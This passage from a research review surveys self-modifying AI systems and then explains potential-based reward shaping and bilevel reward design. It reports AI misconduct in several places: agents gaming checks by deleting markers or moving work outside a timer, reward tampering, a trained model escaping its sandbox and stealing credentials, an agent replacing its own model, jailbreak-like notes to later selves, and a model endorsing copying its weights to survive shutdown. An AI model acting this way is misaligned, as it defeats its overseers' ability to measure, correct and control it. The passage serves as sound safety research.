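The same system produced a false success when Zhang and colleagues gave it a different goal, which was to stop the language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from inventing tool use. The model sometimes did this when its input became very long. In one case, it wrote that six tests had passed and included their output, without having run any of them.

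To detect invented tool use, the agent's program put special markers in the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A model that imitated the record tended to copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text revealed the imitation. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding invented tool use. Once it had done so, it could earn a second point for using tools every time the program called the model. Its score was the average over three tasks.

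Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as keeping better logs and removing invented tool use from the model's output. The other reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. One of these changes removed the markers that the check looked for, although the agent's instructions said to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, so it could keep inventing tool use without the check detecting it.

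The agent changed the record that the check relied on, much as an agent with a delusion box changes its own inputs. It never touched the checking code, which the researchers had hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see that code, so hiding it helped, but protecting a check also requires protecting the records it relies on.

The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is an ordinary change for a programmer to make. But when a system tries 150 changes and favours the highest scores, only one change has to disable the check by accident for the system to rank that version above the honest one. An average of 1.67 would fit full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third, in which case the two agents' scores differed on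 only one task.

This was one case in one run, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often such changes happen. The researchers had also made the change easy by putting the markers in code they were asking the agent to rewrite. The archive recorded every change, so they could examine what had happened. For future systems, they suggest including a part that the system cannot modify, which would evaluate the rest and could stop it.

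### Invitations to change weights and objectives

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) had language models edit their own weights rather than just the code around them. It also tested whether a model could repair a damaged copy of itself, and only larger models succeeded.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) goes further by putting an AI agent inside a neural network's training run. The agent examines the network's internal state, works out what it is failing to learn, and may change the data, the training objective, the update rule or the network's structure while training continues. It also builds its own tools for doing this. One of the company's experiments has a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek improve itself in this way.

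No model in these experiments acted against instructions, so the experiments are evidence of what models can do but not of what they would choose to do. The results still make an independent measure of progress more important. If an agent changes a training objective and then reports progress on the new one, that progress may be as meaningless as the research assistant's higher score after it deleted the citation criterion. Performance on problems the model has not seen is a better measure, if the model has no access to them.

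### Training a model to exploit its reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tests whether a model that has learned to cheat in minor ways will go on to tamper with its reward. The model works through a series of five tasks, and the version trained on each task produces the training examples for the next. An early task rewards flattery. In the final test, on which the model never trains, it can overwrite its own reward function. If it does, it has extended what it learned from lesser cheating to something it was never taught.

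*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reran this series with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using two training methods. In the standard method, the model makes separate attempts at a task and is trained on those that earn enough reward. The researchers started the series three times with this method and never saw the model tamper with its reward. They stopped two of these runs after the second task because the cheating did not carry over.

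The other method lets the model make several attempts in a row, with the earlier ones still in view, until it reaches the required reward. Models trained this way sometimes did overwrite their own reward function. The researchers held fixed the total amount of text the model could write, so the difference did not come from letting it write more.

A plausible explanation is that a model that can look back at failed attempts learns to search for whatever raises the reward. Training on its successes would then strengthen the searching as well as the particular trick, and searching is useful on tasks it has never seen. Both methods started from the same model and series of tasks, but tampering appeared under only one. A developer who finds no tampering in one model should therefore be careful about assuming the next one won't tamper either, even if both began with the same tasks.

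The experiment shows that a model can progress from flattery to tampering with its reward without being trained to tamper. It is much weaker evidence of how common tampering would be in practice, because the researchers arranged the tasks so that each form of cheating prepared the model for the next, then gave it an easy way to edit its reward.

### From exploiting rewards to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied the broader question of whether a model that learns to exploit its rewards also starts to misbehave in ways unrelated to rewards. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it did, and that ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. The training used conversational prompts, and afterwards the model behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out work over many steps.

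IBTimes UK describes this as a model that behaved well when it sensed that someone was watching. A simpler possible explanation is that safety training changed the model's behaviour only in the kinds of situation it covered. Under either explanation, good answers in conversation are poor evidence of how the model will act when it has tools.

The paper found three ways to reduce the misconduct. Two were preventing the model from exploiting rewards and making safety training more varied. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable. This almost eliminated the most blatant misconduct, and Anthropic has confirmed that it uses the technique in training Claude.

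Inoculation prompting may work because permission changes what the model learns from cheating. When a model exploits its reward against its developers' wishes, training strengthens the defiance along with the exploit. If the developers have said that the exploit is allowed, the model isn't defying them, so training doesn't strengthen defiance. This would fit Turner's account of reward as something that strengthens whatever led to it. But a model that has permission to exploit its reward may still learn to do the task badly.

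If this explanation is right, it supports bounded adaptivity over a blanket ban that developers can't enforce. When a system adjusts its own criteria despite a ban and gets a higher reward for it, it learns that breaking rules can increase its reward. If developers permit the same adjustment, the system learns instead that it may change its criteria within limits.

### Anthropic's reward-seeking model

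In 2026, Anthropic carried this kind of training much further. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company trained an Opus-class model with large-scale reinforcement learning on many tasks whose rewards the model could exploit. These tasks came from the company's production training, unlike those Denison and colleagues designed for their experiment. Anthropic thinks a normal training run could plausibly produce a similar model if the company made no serious effort to prevent and detect exploitation.

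The researchers called the model Hacker-Opus. In simulated tests, it escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It then stole credentials and attacked the systems of Anthropic and outside organisations to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Some of its misconduct was unrelated to rewards, such as advising a researcher on building biological weapons. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the same spread from reward hacking to other misconduct.

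Hacker-Opus looks closer to Turner's "reward optimizer" than most trained models do, because stealing an answer key is an elaborate way to get a high score without doing the task. This doesn't contradict Turner's argument, which allowed for systems that already act on thoughts about reward.

Anthropic chose tasks with weaknesses and left out the protections it normally uses. Hacker-Opus therefore shows what can happen without those protections, but it is weak evidence of how often Anthropic's released models tamper with rewards. The setting was simulated, but reported incidents make the attacks more plausible. Tangermann also reports that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had hacked the systems of three organisations during testing, shortly after OpenAI revealed that some of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. An escape by Anthropic's Mythos model, which the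 company disclosed in April, is different because the testers had challenged it to get out.

### A repair that replaced the model

A system can also change itself as a side effect of ordinary work. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that did this during a routine maintenance task.

The experiment used an open-weights model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, in two places. One copy powered the coding agent and another powered an application that the agent maintained, and both loaded from the same stored weights. The application translated plain-language requests into commands in "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. It scored 0% at the start because the model had never seen the language.

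Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent could edit the application, run tests, use training tools, access the model's weights and deploy a new model. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, so it trained that model further and replaced it with the new version. The new model then powered the application and every future instance of the agent.

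Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. More capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

The agent was trying to repair the application, but its successors shared the application's model, so it changed them too. Like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, it did not try to avoid modifying itself. A theory of tampering incentives would not have predicted the change, because the agent had no goal or reward it would gain from altering.

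But the effects went beyond query translation. Irregular showed that a model retrained by an agent could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later, without access to the original source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal the model had learned. An agent can therefore weaken its successors' restraints without evaluating whether they should have them.

The experiment was contrived in ways that made retraining attractive. The model could not have known an invented language, and the agent had everything it needed to retrain it. Engineers often fix a model's errors by training it, so the agent's choice was reasonable in its position, and no instruction prohibited it. The problem was that nobody had decided whether an agent permitted to train and deploy models could use those permissions to replace itself. Irregular recommends that organisations decide in advance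 whether an agent's task includes changing the model, and that they separately evaluate and approve any new model before it goes into service.

### Unprompted gaming and notes to a later self

Models have also interfered with their evaluation in tests that weren't designed to tempt them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of published findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two cases from automated evaluations of AI research ability. In one, the model had to make training code run faster. It moved the work into a part of the program the timer did not cover, so the measured time fell although the code was no more efficient. In the other, the model had to forecast a data series. It found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them.

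Anthropic had not seen either trick in an earlier model. Neither required access to the grader's code. Like the agent that deleted the markers, the model changed the scoring rule's inputs rather than the rule itself. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they come from ordinary evaluations, so the objection that researchers staged them is weaker here than for Hacker-Opus.

Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*, reports that some OpenAI models put unauthorised instructions into their own summaries during reinforcement learning. A model writes such a summary when a long task fills the space it has for text, then continues from the summary after a reset. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model ignore its restrictions. At least one false instruction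 changed later behaviour.

As with the research assistant that rewrites its standing instructions, the change takes effect without new weights. During training, however, it may become lasting. If a model writes itself an instruction to ignore a restriction, follows it and gets a higher reward, training will make the model more likely to do both again. A long training run probably produces a huge number of summaries, so 27 may be a tiny fraction, but training can make a rare behaviour common if the reward is high enough.

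Popular AI concludes that developers should treat anything one instance of an agent writes and a later instance trusts as a security boundary. The research assistant's company might lock the file that holds the assistant's criteria but still let the assistant write "the citation rule no longer applies" in its notes.

### When models edit their own principles

The most encouraging result comes from a November 2026 experiment in which the writer Ramez Naam let models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Developers often call such a document a constitution. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) considers these documents the place where alignment work can have the most effect.

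Naam (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* that every model in the experiment made itself stricter in some ways. Each added rules to be more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made it. Naam calls the experiment surprisingly positive but also warns about Anthropic and loss of control.

The shared changes are roughly what current-utility evaluation predicts. A model trained to value honesty will probably judge a document by that standard and find that it could cover honesty more fully. The experiment is good evidence that these models will add protections for people when invited to change their rules. But it provides little evidence about a model whose training went wrong, since such a model would judge the document by different values.

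Some of the added rules sound kind but could also make a model harder to correct. Putting society above the company protects users from a developer that wants to exploit them, but it could also give a model a reason to resist retraining if it predicts that the change would leave society worse off.

A model's beliefs about its own moral status could also make it harder to correct. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a researcher trained a model on artificial documents so that it believed advanced AI systems count as moral persons in 2027. In a conversation about the welfare of models, it declared itself a moral person, argued with the auditor and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to survive a shutdown. It behaved much like the original model in other scenarios, which involved moral conflicts between people and AI systems but raised the question of moral status less directly.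 The effect was strongest where shutdown was at issue, which is where corrigibility matters most. However, endorsing an escape doesn't show that the model would attempt one, and the researcher had instilled the belief on purpose.

### What an edited document shows about conduct

A document affects a model's behavior only if developers train the model on it or the model reads it while working. Even then, the wording of a new rule may make little difference. *Constitutional AI Alignment* notes that in Anthropic's early research, an instruction as short as "Be as harmless and ethical as possible" worked surprisingly well, while the company's later document had grown to 22,000 words. Longer documents can add nuance, but they are also more likely to contain contradictions, and a capable model will eventually face a situation where two of its rules conflict. A model that adds well-meant rules one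 at a time could easily create such conflicts.

The larger difficulty is that editing a document shows what a model writes, which may differ from how it acts. After safety training, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in conversational tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Such a model might well add the same honesty rules as every model in Naam's experiment, and then its edits would not distinguish it from a model that is honest in its work.

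What models write about themselves may also depend on the question they are asked. *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* used self-reports from 22 models to investigate whether friendliness is an attractor, a state that a system tends to move towards once it is close enough. Its answer was "probably not", whereas Naam found that every model moved its rules in a friendly direction. These results are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can improve a document when invited to without generally tending to become friendlier. Neither study shows what happens when the changes build on one another.

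Naam's experiment shows at most the direction of a first round of edits. Miller and colleagues' paperclip maker ended up opposing its original goal through a series of changes that each looked good at the time, and repeated edits to a constitution could drift in a similar way. Testing this would mean training a model on the edited document, letting that model make its own edits, and repeating the process several times, then comparing how the successive models act when they have tools and something to gain, using a standard that none of them had written.

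## Reward changes that cannot alter the best behaviour

Developers who let a system edit its reward could avoid judging each edit by permitting only additions whose form has been proven to leave the best policy unchanged. This is the strictest version of bounded adaptivity. The core objective is a fixed base reward, and the adaptive part is an extra term that the system adds to it.

Such additions come from reward shaping, an old technique for speeding up learning. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so an agent that starts by acting at random may go a long time without receiving one. Shaping adds small rewards along the way for apparent progress. The agent trains on the sum of the base reward and these additions, but people still measure its performance by the base reward alone.

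### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

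The same thing can happen in a corridor of five cells, where an agent starts in cell 1 and the goal is cell 5. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward and reaching the goal adds 10, so walking straight there gives 10 − 4 = 6. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right. A step right and a step back now add 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent gets the most reward by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal.

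Penalising steps away from the goal fixes the problem. Each cell has a potential equal to −3 times its distance from the goal in steps, so the five potentials are −12, −9, −6, −3 and 0. At each step the agent receives the change in potential as a bonus. A step right adds 3 and a step left subtracts 3, so the bonuses for a round trip sum to zero.

| Route | Base reward | With the plain bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
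| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the goal | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 round trips, then the goal | −14 | 28 | −2 |
| 100 round trips, then the goal | −194 | 118 | −182 |

The potential-based bonus adds 12 to every route, so the ranking stays as it was.

### Why the terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the potential of state $s$, let $s'$ be the state that follows, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. The permitted addition is

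$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted additions sum to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in the middle of the path appears twice in the sum, once when the agent arrives and once when it leaves, with opposite signs and the same discount. These terms cancel, leaving only those for the first and last states. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the last state's term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes, and adding the same constant to every policy's return cannot change which policy is best.

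With discounting, a single loop may still earn a bonus. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first round trip in the corridor earns 2.28. But an agent that shuttled back and forth forever would collect 12 in bonuses, the same as an agent that walked straight to the goal. The guarantee is that no route collects more than another in the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes this point against the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward.

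The same cancellation applies from any state onwards. If $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, the value with shaping is

$$Q^\pi_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds for every policy, including bad ones. A policy that falls 1 point short of the best with shaping therefore also falls 1 point short without it.

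Ng and colleagues also proved that an addition not based on a potential may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. Designers who know their environment well can safely allow other additions, but a rule that has to hold in every environment can allow only those based on potentials. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also harmless.

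A potential acts as a guess about how promising each state is. If the guess were perfect, every state would have a shaped value of zero, and the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a fixed potential has the same effect, for several common learning algorithms, as giving the agent those guesses as its initial estimates of value. Learning starts out faster if the guesses are good and slower if they are bad, and experience then corrects them.

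Potential-based shaping may speed up learning only slightly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain. The potential-based terms were easier to tune, however, because their exact size mattered less.

### Potentials that change during training

A system that learns as it goes will want to revise its guesses. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potential may change at every step, as long as the calculation uses the potential each state had when the agent arrived there:

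$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times of arrival at $s$ and $s'$. The terms cancel as before, because the potential added when the agent arrives in a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Some agents received a random potential between 0 and 50 for each state they entered. Others received a random potential between zero and the distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from the goal. Neither potential ever stopped changing. Both groups learned more slowly than agents without shaping but still found the 41-step route. This result contradicted a published view that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its reward has stopped changing.

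Developers who want bounded adaptivity can let the system supply $\Phi$ and have fixed code compute $F$, without having to trust the system's choice of potential. Suppose the system tries to wirehead by giving the next state a potential of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 900 on arrival. One step later it loses 1,000, which is worth 900 after discounting and so cancels the gain.

The system could delay the offsetting loss of reward only by raising the potential further at every step. To earn a bonus of 1 per step, starting from a potential of zero, it would need a potential of more than 370,000 after 100 steps, and the potential would have to keep growing. The proof excludes this by requiring the potential to stay within fixed bounds, so the system must not be able to change those bounds.

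### Ways to lose the guarantee

Small bookkeeping mistakes, such as mishandling the end of an episode, are enough to break the result. Suppose the corridor also has a door in cell 1 that ends the episode. Under the base reward, leaving through it takes one step and is worth −1, while walking to the goal is worth 6. If the state behind the door has a potential of 20, leaving earns −1 + 20 + 12 = 31, compared with 18 for reaching the goal. The agent keeps the 20 because the episode ends before a later step can subtract it. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this, but a potential the system learns won't be zero there unless the code forces it to be.

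Designers often want guidance to fade as the agent improves, so they multiply the bonus by a shrinking weight. This also breaks the guarantee. If the weight halves just after the agent steps right in the corridor, the agent gains 3 on the way out and loses only 1.5 on the way back. The weight has to go inside the potential, which makes the bonus $\gamma w_{t+1}\Phi(s') - w_t\Phi(s)$.

Many training programs also store old steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma notes that the terms stop cancelling if a program updates the potential for the state where a stored step ends but not for the state where it starts. Updating both potentials keeps each version of the reward valid by itself, but the agent then faces a series of different learning problems, which the proof for changing potentials does not cover.

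Potentials that depend on the action are riskier. The shaped value becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so different actions in the same state can have different amounts subtracted. If two actions are worth 6 and 5 and have potentials of 3 and 0, their shaped values are 3 and 5, and the agent picks the worse action unless it adds the potential back before choosing.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) found that a method published in 2015 adds back the wrong amount. The method learns a potential from any advice that a person or another agent gives. The agent should add back the current potential, which moves away from zero as soon as the agent starts learning from the advice. The method's inventors had argued that the agent had nothing to add back if the potential started at zero.

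Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the error on a grid of four cells by advising an agent to move away from the goal. The agent failed to settle on the shortest route, even when they made it explore more. The original experiments could not expose the error because they had used helpful advice.

With this correction, which added back the current potential, the agent found the shortest route despite bad advice, but it learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the reward unchanged and instead biasing the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, with the bias falling to zero over time. This method sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when it was bad.

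### Which adaptive methods have a proof

Bahrpeyma's survey sorts methods by the strongest result anyone has established for each. It counts 21 methods that add a changing term to a fixed base reward. One of them appears in two rows below because its guarantee depends on the setting.

| Support for the method | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that the best behaviour stays exactly the same | 6 | The agent's current estimates of value serve as the potential |
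| Proof that any distortion vanishes in the long run | 1 | Prior beliefs about the reward fade as evidence comes in |
| A weaker or narrower theorem | 4 | A second learner designs the bonus, with a proof that training converges |
| No proof, but the method checks bonuses against measured performance | 5 | The method tunes the weight on a bonus to raise the base reward |
| Experiments alone | 6 | The agent earns a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states |

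Novelty bonuses show why the difference matters, because they help an agent explore but may also lead it to prefer exploring to finishing the task. Two of the six methods with an exact proof correct these bonuses. The more recent one, ADOPS, uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of novelty bonuses, which earlier corrections had lost. Its proof assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

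All six exact methods derive the bonus from the agent's experience. None of the methods that choose their bonus by measured performance has an exact proof, although only these methods can detect a harmful bonus. Bahrpeyma presents this as a pattern in a hand-picked set of methods, not as an impossibility. It is probably a gap in the research, because a system could choose its potential by measured performance and still add only differences in potential to the reward.

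A 2026 method by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko follows a similar design. A model that handles both images and text compares the agent's attempts, and the system learns a potential from those comparisons. But the system recalculates its stored rewards each time the potential changes, and Bahrpeyma could not confirm that the proof covers this step.

Even an exact proof concerns only the form of the added term. Bahrpeyma warns that it does not show that a large neural network trained on stored experience will behave as the theory describes. When the potential depends on the learner's own estimates, the proof applies to a larger process that includes the learner, and preserving the best policy in that process does not by itself preserve it in the original task. The result does not apply to methods that replace the base reward with a learned one, because they have no separate base reward whose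 best policy could be preserved.

### What shaping cannot fix

The theorem describes the best policy, and most training stops well short of it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the damage from a terrible potential as limited, because it slows learning but doesn't change the best policy. This is fair for a small maze where the agent can try everything. A large model's training may end before it reaches the best policy, and the policy it has by then can depend heavily on the potential. Bahrpeyma cites work that found settings where potential-based shaping substantially lowered performance. In another study, adding the same constant to every potential improved learning in deep networks, although in the idealised theory it should make no difference.

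With several agents, shaping can change even the final result. Devlin and Kudenko had two agents play a game in which they could take a small, safe reward or try to coordinate for a larger one. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time, and random potentials raised that rate. The theorem guarantees only that the set of equilibria stays the same (an equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone). Shaping still influenced which equilibrium the agents reached, and in this game the influence happened to help.

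The guarantee also holds for a bad base reward. If the research assistant's judge accepts any link as a citation, scattering irrelevant links remains the best policy under every permitted potential, and a well-chosen potential would help the assistant find that policy sooner. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has the same weakness, because it preserves whatever goal it starts with.

The research assistant could use a potential to reward itself for finding a relevant source during a search, provided that it subtracted the same amount when it finished the report. Without discounting, these adjustments would add the same total to every report on a given question, so they would have no effect if the company trains by comparing the reports' total scores. They could help only if the training gave credit for individual steps.

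The assistant could not add a criterion to the final score, because that might change which report is best. The rule would therefore forbid the changing criteria that Shao and colleagues used, including the ones that penalised copying. A company that adopted the rule would still need people to notice when the list of criteria was wrong and rewrite it.

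## Rewards that adapt under a fixed outer objective

A company that wants its assistant's criteria to change, even in ways that change which report scores best, can test each new list of criteria by training an assistant on it. The company then scores that assistant on a measure that neither the assistant nor the list's author can edit. In this two-level design, an inner loop trains a policy on an adaptive reward, and an outer loop changes the reward so that the trained policy does better on the fixed measure, called the outer objective. Unlike a potential-based term, the adaptive reward can take any form, so there is no proof that it is harmless, and safety depends heavily on the outer objective.

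### One problem inside another

Let $\phi$ stand for everything about the reward that may change, such as the criteria and their weights, and let $R_\phi(y)$ be the reward for an output $y$. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy settings $\theta$ that earn the most reward:

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y)\big]$$

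The outer problem is to find the reward whose policy does best on the outer measure $M$:

$$\max_\phi \; M\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big)$$

The reward affects $M$ only through the policy it produces. $M$ scores reports the same way whatever the list contains, so deleting the citation criterion helps only if the assistant trained on the shorter list writes better reports.

Suppose the company has hidden expert notes on 200 questions, setting out what a sound report must establish. One cycle then goes like this:

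1. A model called the proposer drafts four lists of criteria.
2. The company trains four copies of the assistant from the same starting point, one on each list.
3. Each copy writes reports on the 200 questions, and a checker counts how many establish what the experts wrote down, with citations that hold up.
4. The company keeps the best list, or trains the proposer on the four results, and starts again.

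The results might look like this.

| List of criteria | Average reward after training | Reports that pass the outer check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.80 | 60% |
| Without the citation criterion | 0.92 | 50% |
| More weight on expert disagreement | 0.74 | 66% |
| New criterion: states how sure it is | 0.78 | 64% |

The list with the highest reward produces the worst assistant. Each number in the last column requires a whole training run and doesn't show why a list did well or badly.

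### Why not train on the outer objective directly?

A separate reward can be useful even when the company has a measure it trusts. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which reward function leads a given agent to do best by its designer's objective. This is the optimal reward problem, and the answer is often a reward that differs from the objective. In a standard example, the designer judges an agent only by how much it eats, and the agent cannot eat while thirsty. Rewarding it for drinking as well may help it learn to eat more.

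Jonathan Sorg, working with Singh and Lewis, connected this to limits on the agent's planning and learning. An agent that could plan perfectly would do best with the designer's objective as its reward. A separate reward helps an agent that looks only a few steps ahead or has little time to learn, because it can point the agent towards things whose value the agent would otherwise miss.

Evolution is similar, with reproductive success as the outer objective and hunger and pain as the adaptive reward. It did not make reproductive success people's overriding goal, and a policy from a two-level design may likewise do well on $M$ without having $M$ as its goal.

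Early outer loops either varied the reward and kept the versions that worked, or adjusted it using gradients computed through the agent's learning. In *Eureka* (2023), Jason Ma and colleagues instead had a language model write reward functions as code and improve them using feedback from training. The model did not change, so it retained nothing from one search to the next.

### A proposer that learns from its trials

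Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train the proposer too. It is a small language model with half a billion parameters, and it writes short formulas that combine a few ready-made signals. For tasks in a simulated household, $g_1$ records whether the policy completed the task, while $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ give the average quality of its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible formula is

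$$R_\phi = g_1 + g_2 \cdot \frac{g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}$$

A successful attempt with signals of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0 earns $1 + 0.25 - 0 = 1.25$.

In each round the proposer writes several formulas, and each formula trains one policy. The outer measure is how often that policy succeeds on the fifth of the training tasks that inner training leaves out. If the policies score $v_1, \dots, v_n$, with mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$, the proposer's own training signal for formula $i$ is

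$$A_i = \frac{v_i - \bar v}{\sigma_v}$$

The proposer becomes more likely to generate formulas that produce better policies than the others in their round, and less likely to generate the rest. In the research assistant example, it would learn to stop leaving out the citation criterion without anyone telling it what citations are for.

Cheng and colleagues tried two versions. One tests every formula on a fresh copy of the same model, then uses the best formula from the last round to train a final policy. The other changes the reward during training and starts each round from the best policy of the previous one. They tested both on household tasks (ALFWorld) and elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld) and got these success rates.

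| Reward | Household, familiar kinds of task | Household, new kinds | Science, familiar kinds | Science, new kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task success only | 76.6% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Equal average of all signals | 88.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| Best earlier hand-designed reward | 89.1% | 56.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| Learned formula | 91.0% | 65.0% | 47.7% | 30.1% |
| Formula that changes during training | 91.8% | 76.4% | 98.2% | 31.3% |

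The household results are impressive, especially on kinds of task that the search never used. In the science results, the changing formula raised success on familiar kinds of task from 46.9% to 98.2%, but added less than 5 percentage points on new kinds. This shows the usual limit, that most of the gain is on what the outer measure contains, which here was only familiar kinds of task.

In mathematics, a policy could easily exploit some of the ready-made signals, such as one that checks for the correct answer anywhere in the output. Averaging all the signals raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 82.6% to 86.5% but lowered it on competition problems from 58.8% to 55.8%. The learned formula reached 87.0% and 60.2%. In another test, the researchers reversed one signal so that it penalised correct formatting, and the proposer learned to give it a negative weight. This is the best evidence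 that an outer loop can repair a mistake in the adaptive reward.

Some of the gain might come from trying many rewards, however they are chosen. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave three proposers the same search budget on grade-school problems. The final policy scored 79.2% with the learning proposer, 77.2% with GPT-4o and 76.5% with random formulas, compared with 75.8% when only correct answers were rewarded. GPT-4o is a much larger model, and it read earlier results but didn't train on them. Learning from the trials helped, but only by a couple of points.

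The method requires a lot of training. On the household tasks, the first version ran 16 rounds with eight formulas each, or 128 training runs before the final one. These tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a program can check whether an answer is right or a task is complete. A company training a research assistant has no such check for most of what it wants.

### When the outer objective is a person's satisfaction

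Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a two-level design for goals that no program can check. People usually judge an AI system's action before anyone has seen its consequences, and Silver and Sutton object that the system then cannot discover good strategies that the judges underrate. They prefer signals measured in the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or a person's resting heart rate.

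No single signal captures what a user wants, so a neural network would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and those reports would adjust the network. User feedback is the outer objective, and the mix of signals is the adaptive reward. A little feedback could steer a lot of learning because the signals arrive continuously between reports.

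Silver and Sutton present this partly as a safety measure. A system told to make paperclips need not consume the Earth's resources, because signs of human concern would change its reward first. They compare this to people revising the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming those goals. They accept that the approach does not guarantee perfect alignment.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the plan would fail once systems became capable enough. A system could game each signal, for example by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker to raise the step count, or by drugging the user to increase sleep. An outer loop that chooses among the available rewards doesn't help if they all lead to dangerous behaviour, and Byrnes calls the set of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". Making user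 feedback the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the system can then force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

He also doubts that people can rely on correcting the reward as they go. At present, developers who see an agent misbehave can switch it off, change the reward and try again. An agent that plans well enough will work around that intervention, perhaps by hiding what it is doing. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, a fitness assistant that scores its plans by steps and heart rate would have a reason to prevent a complaint that would change the mix of the two.

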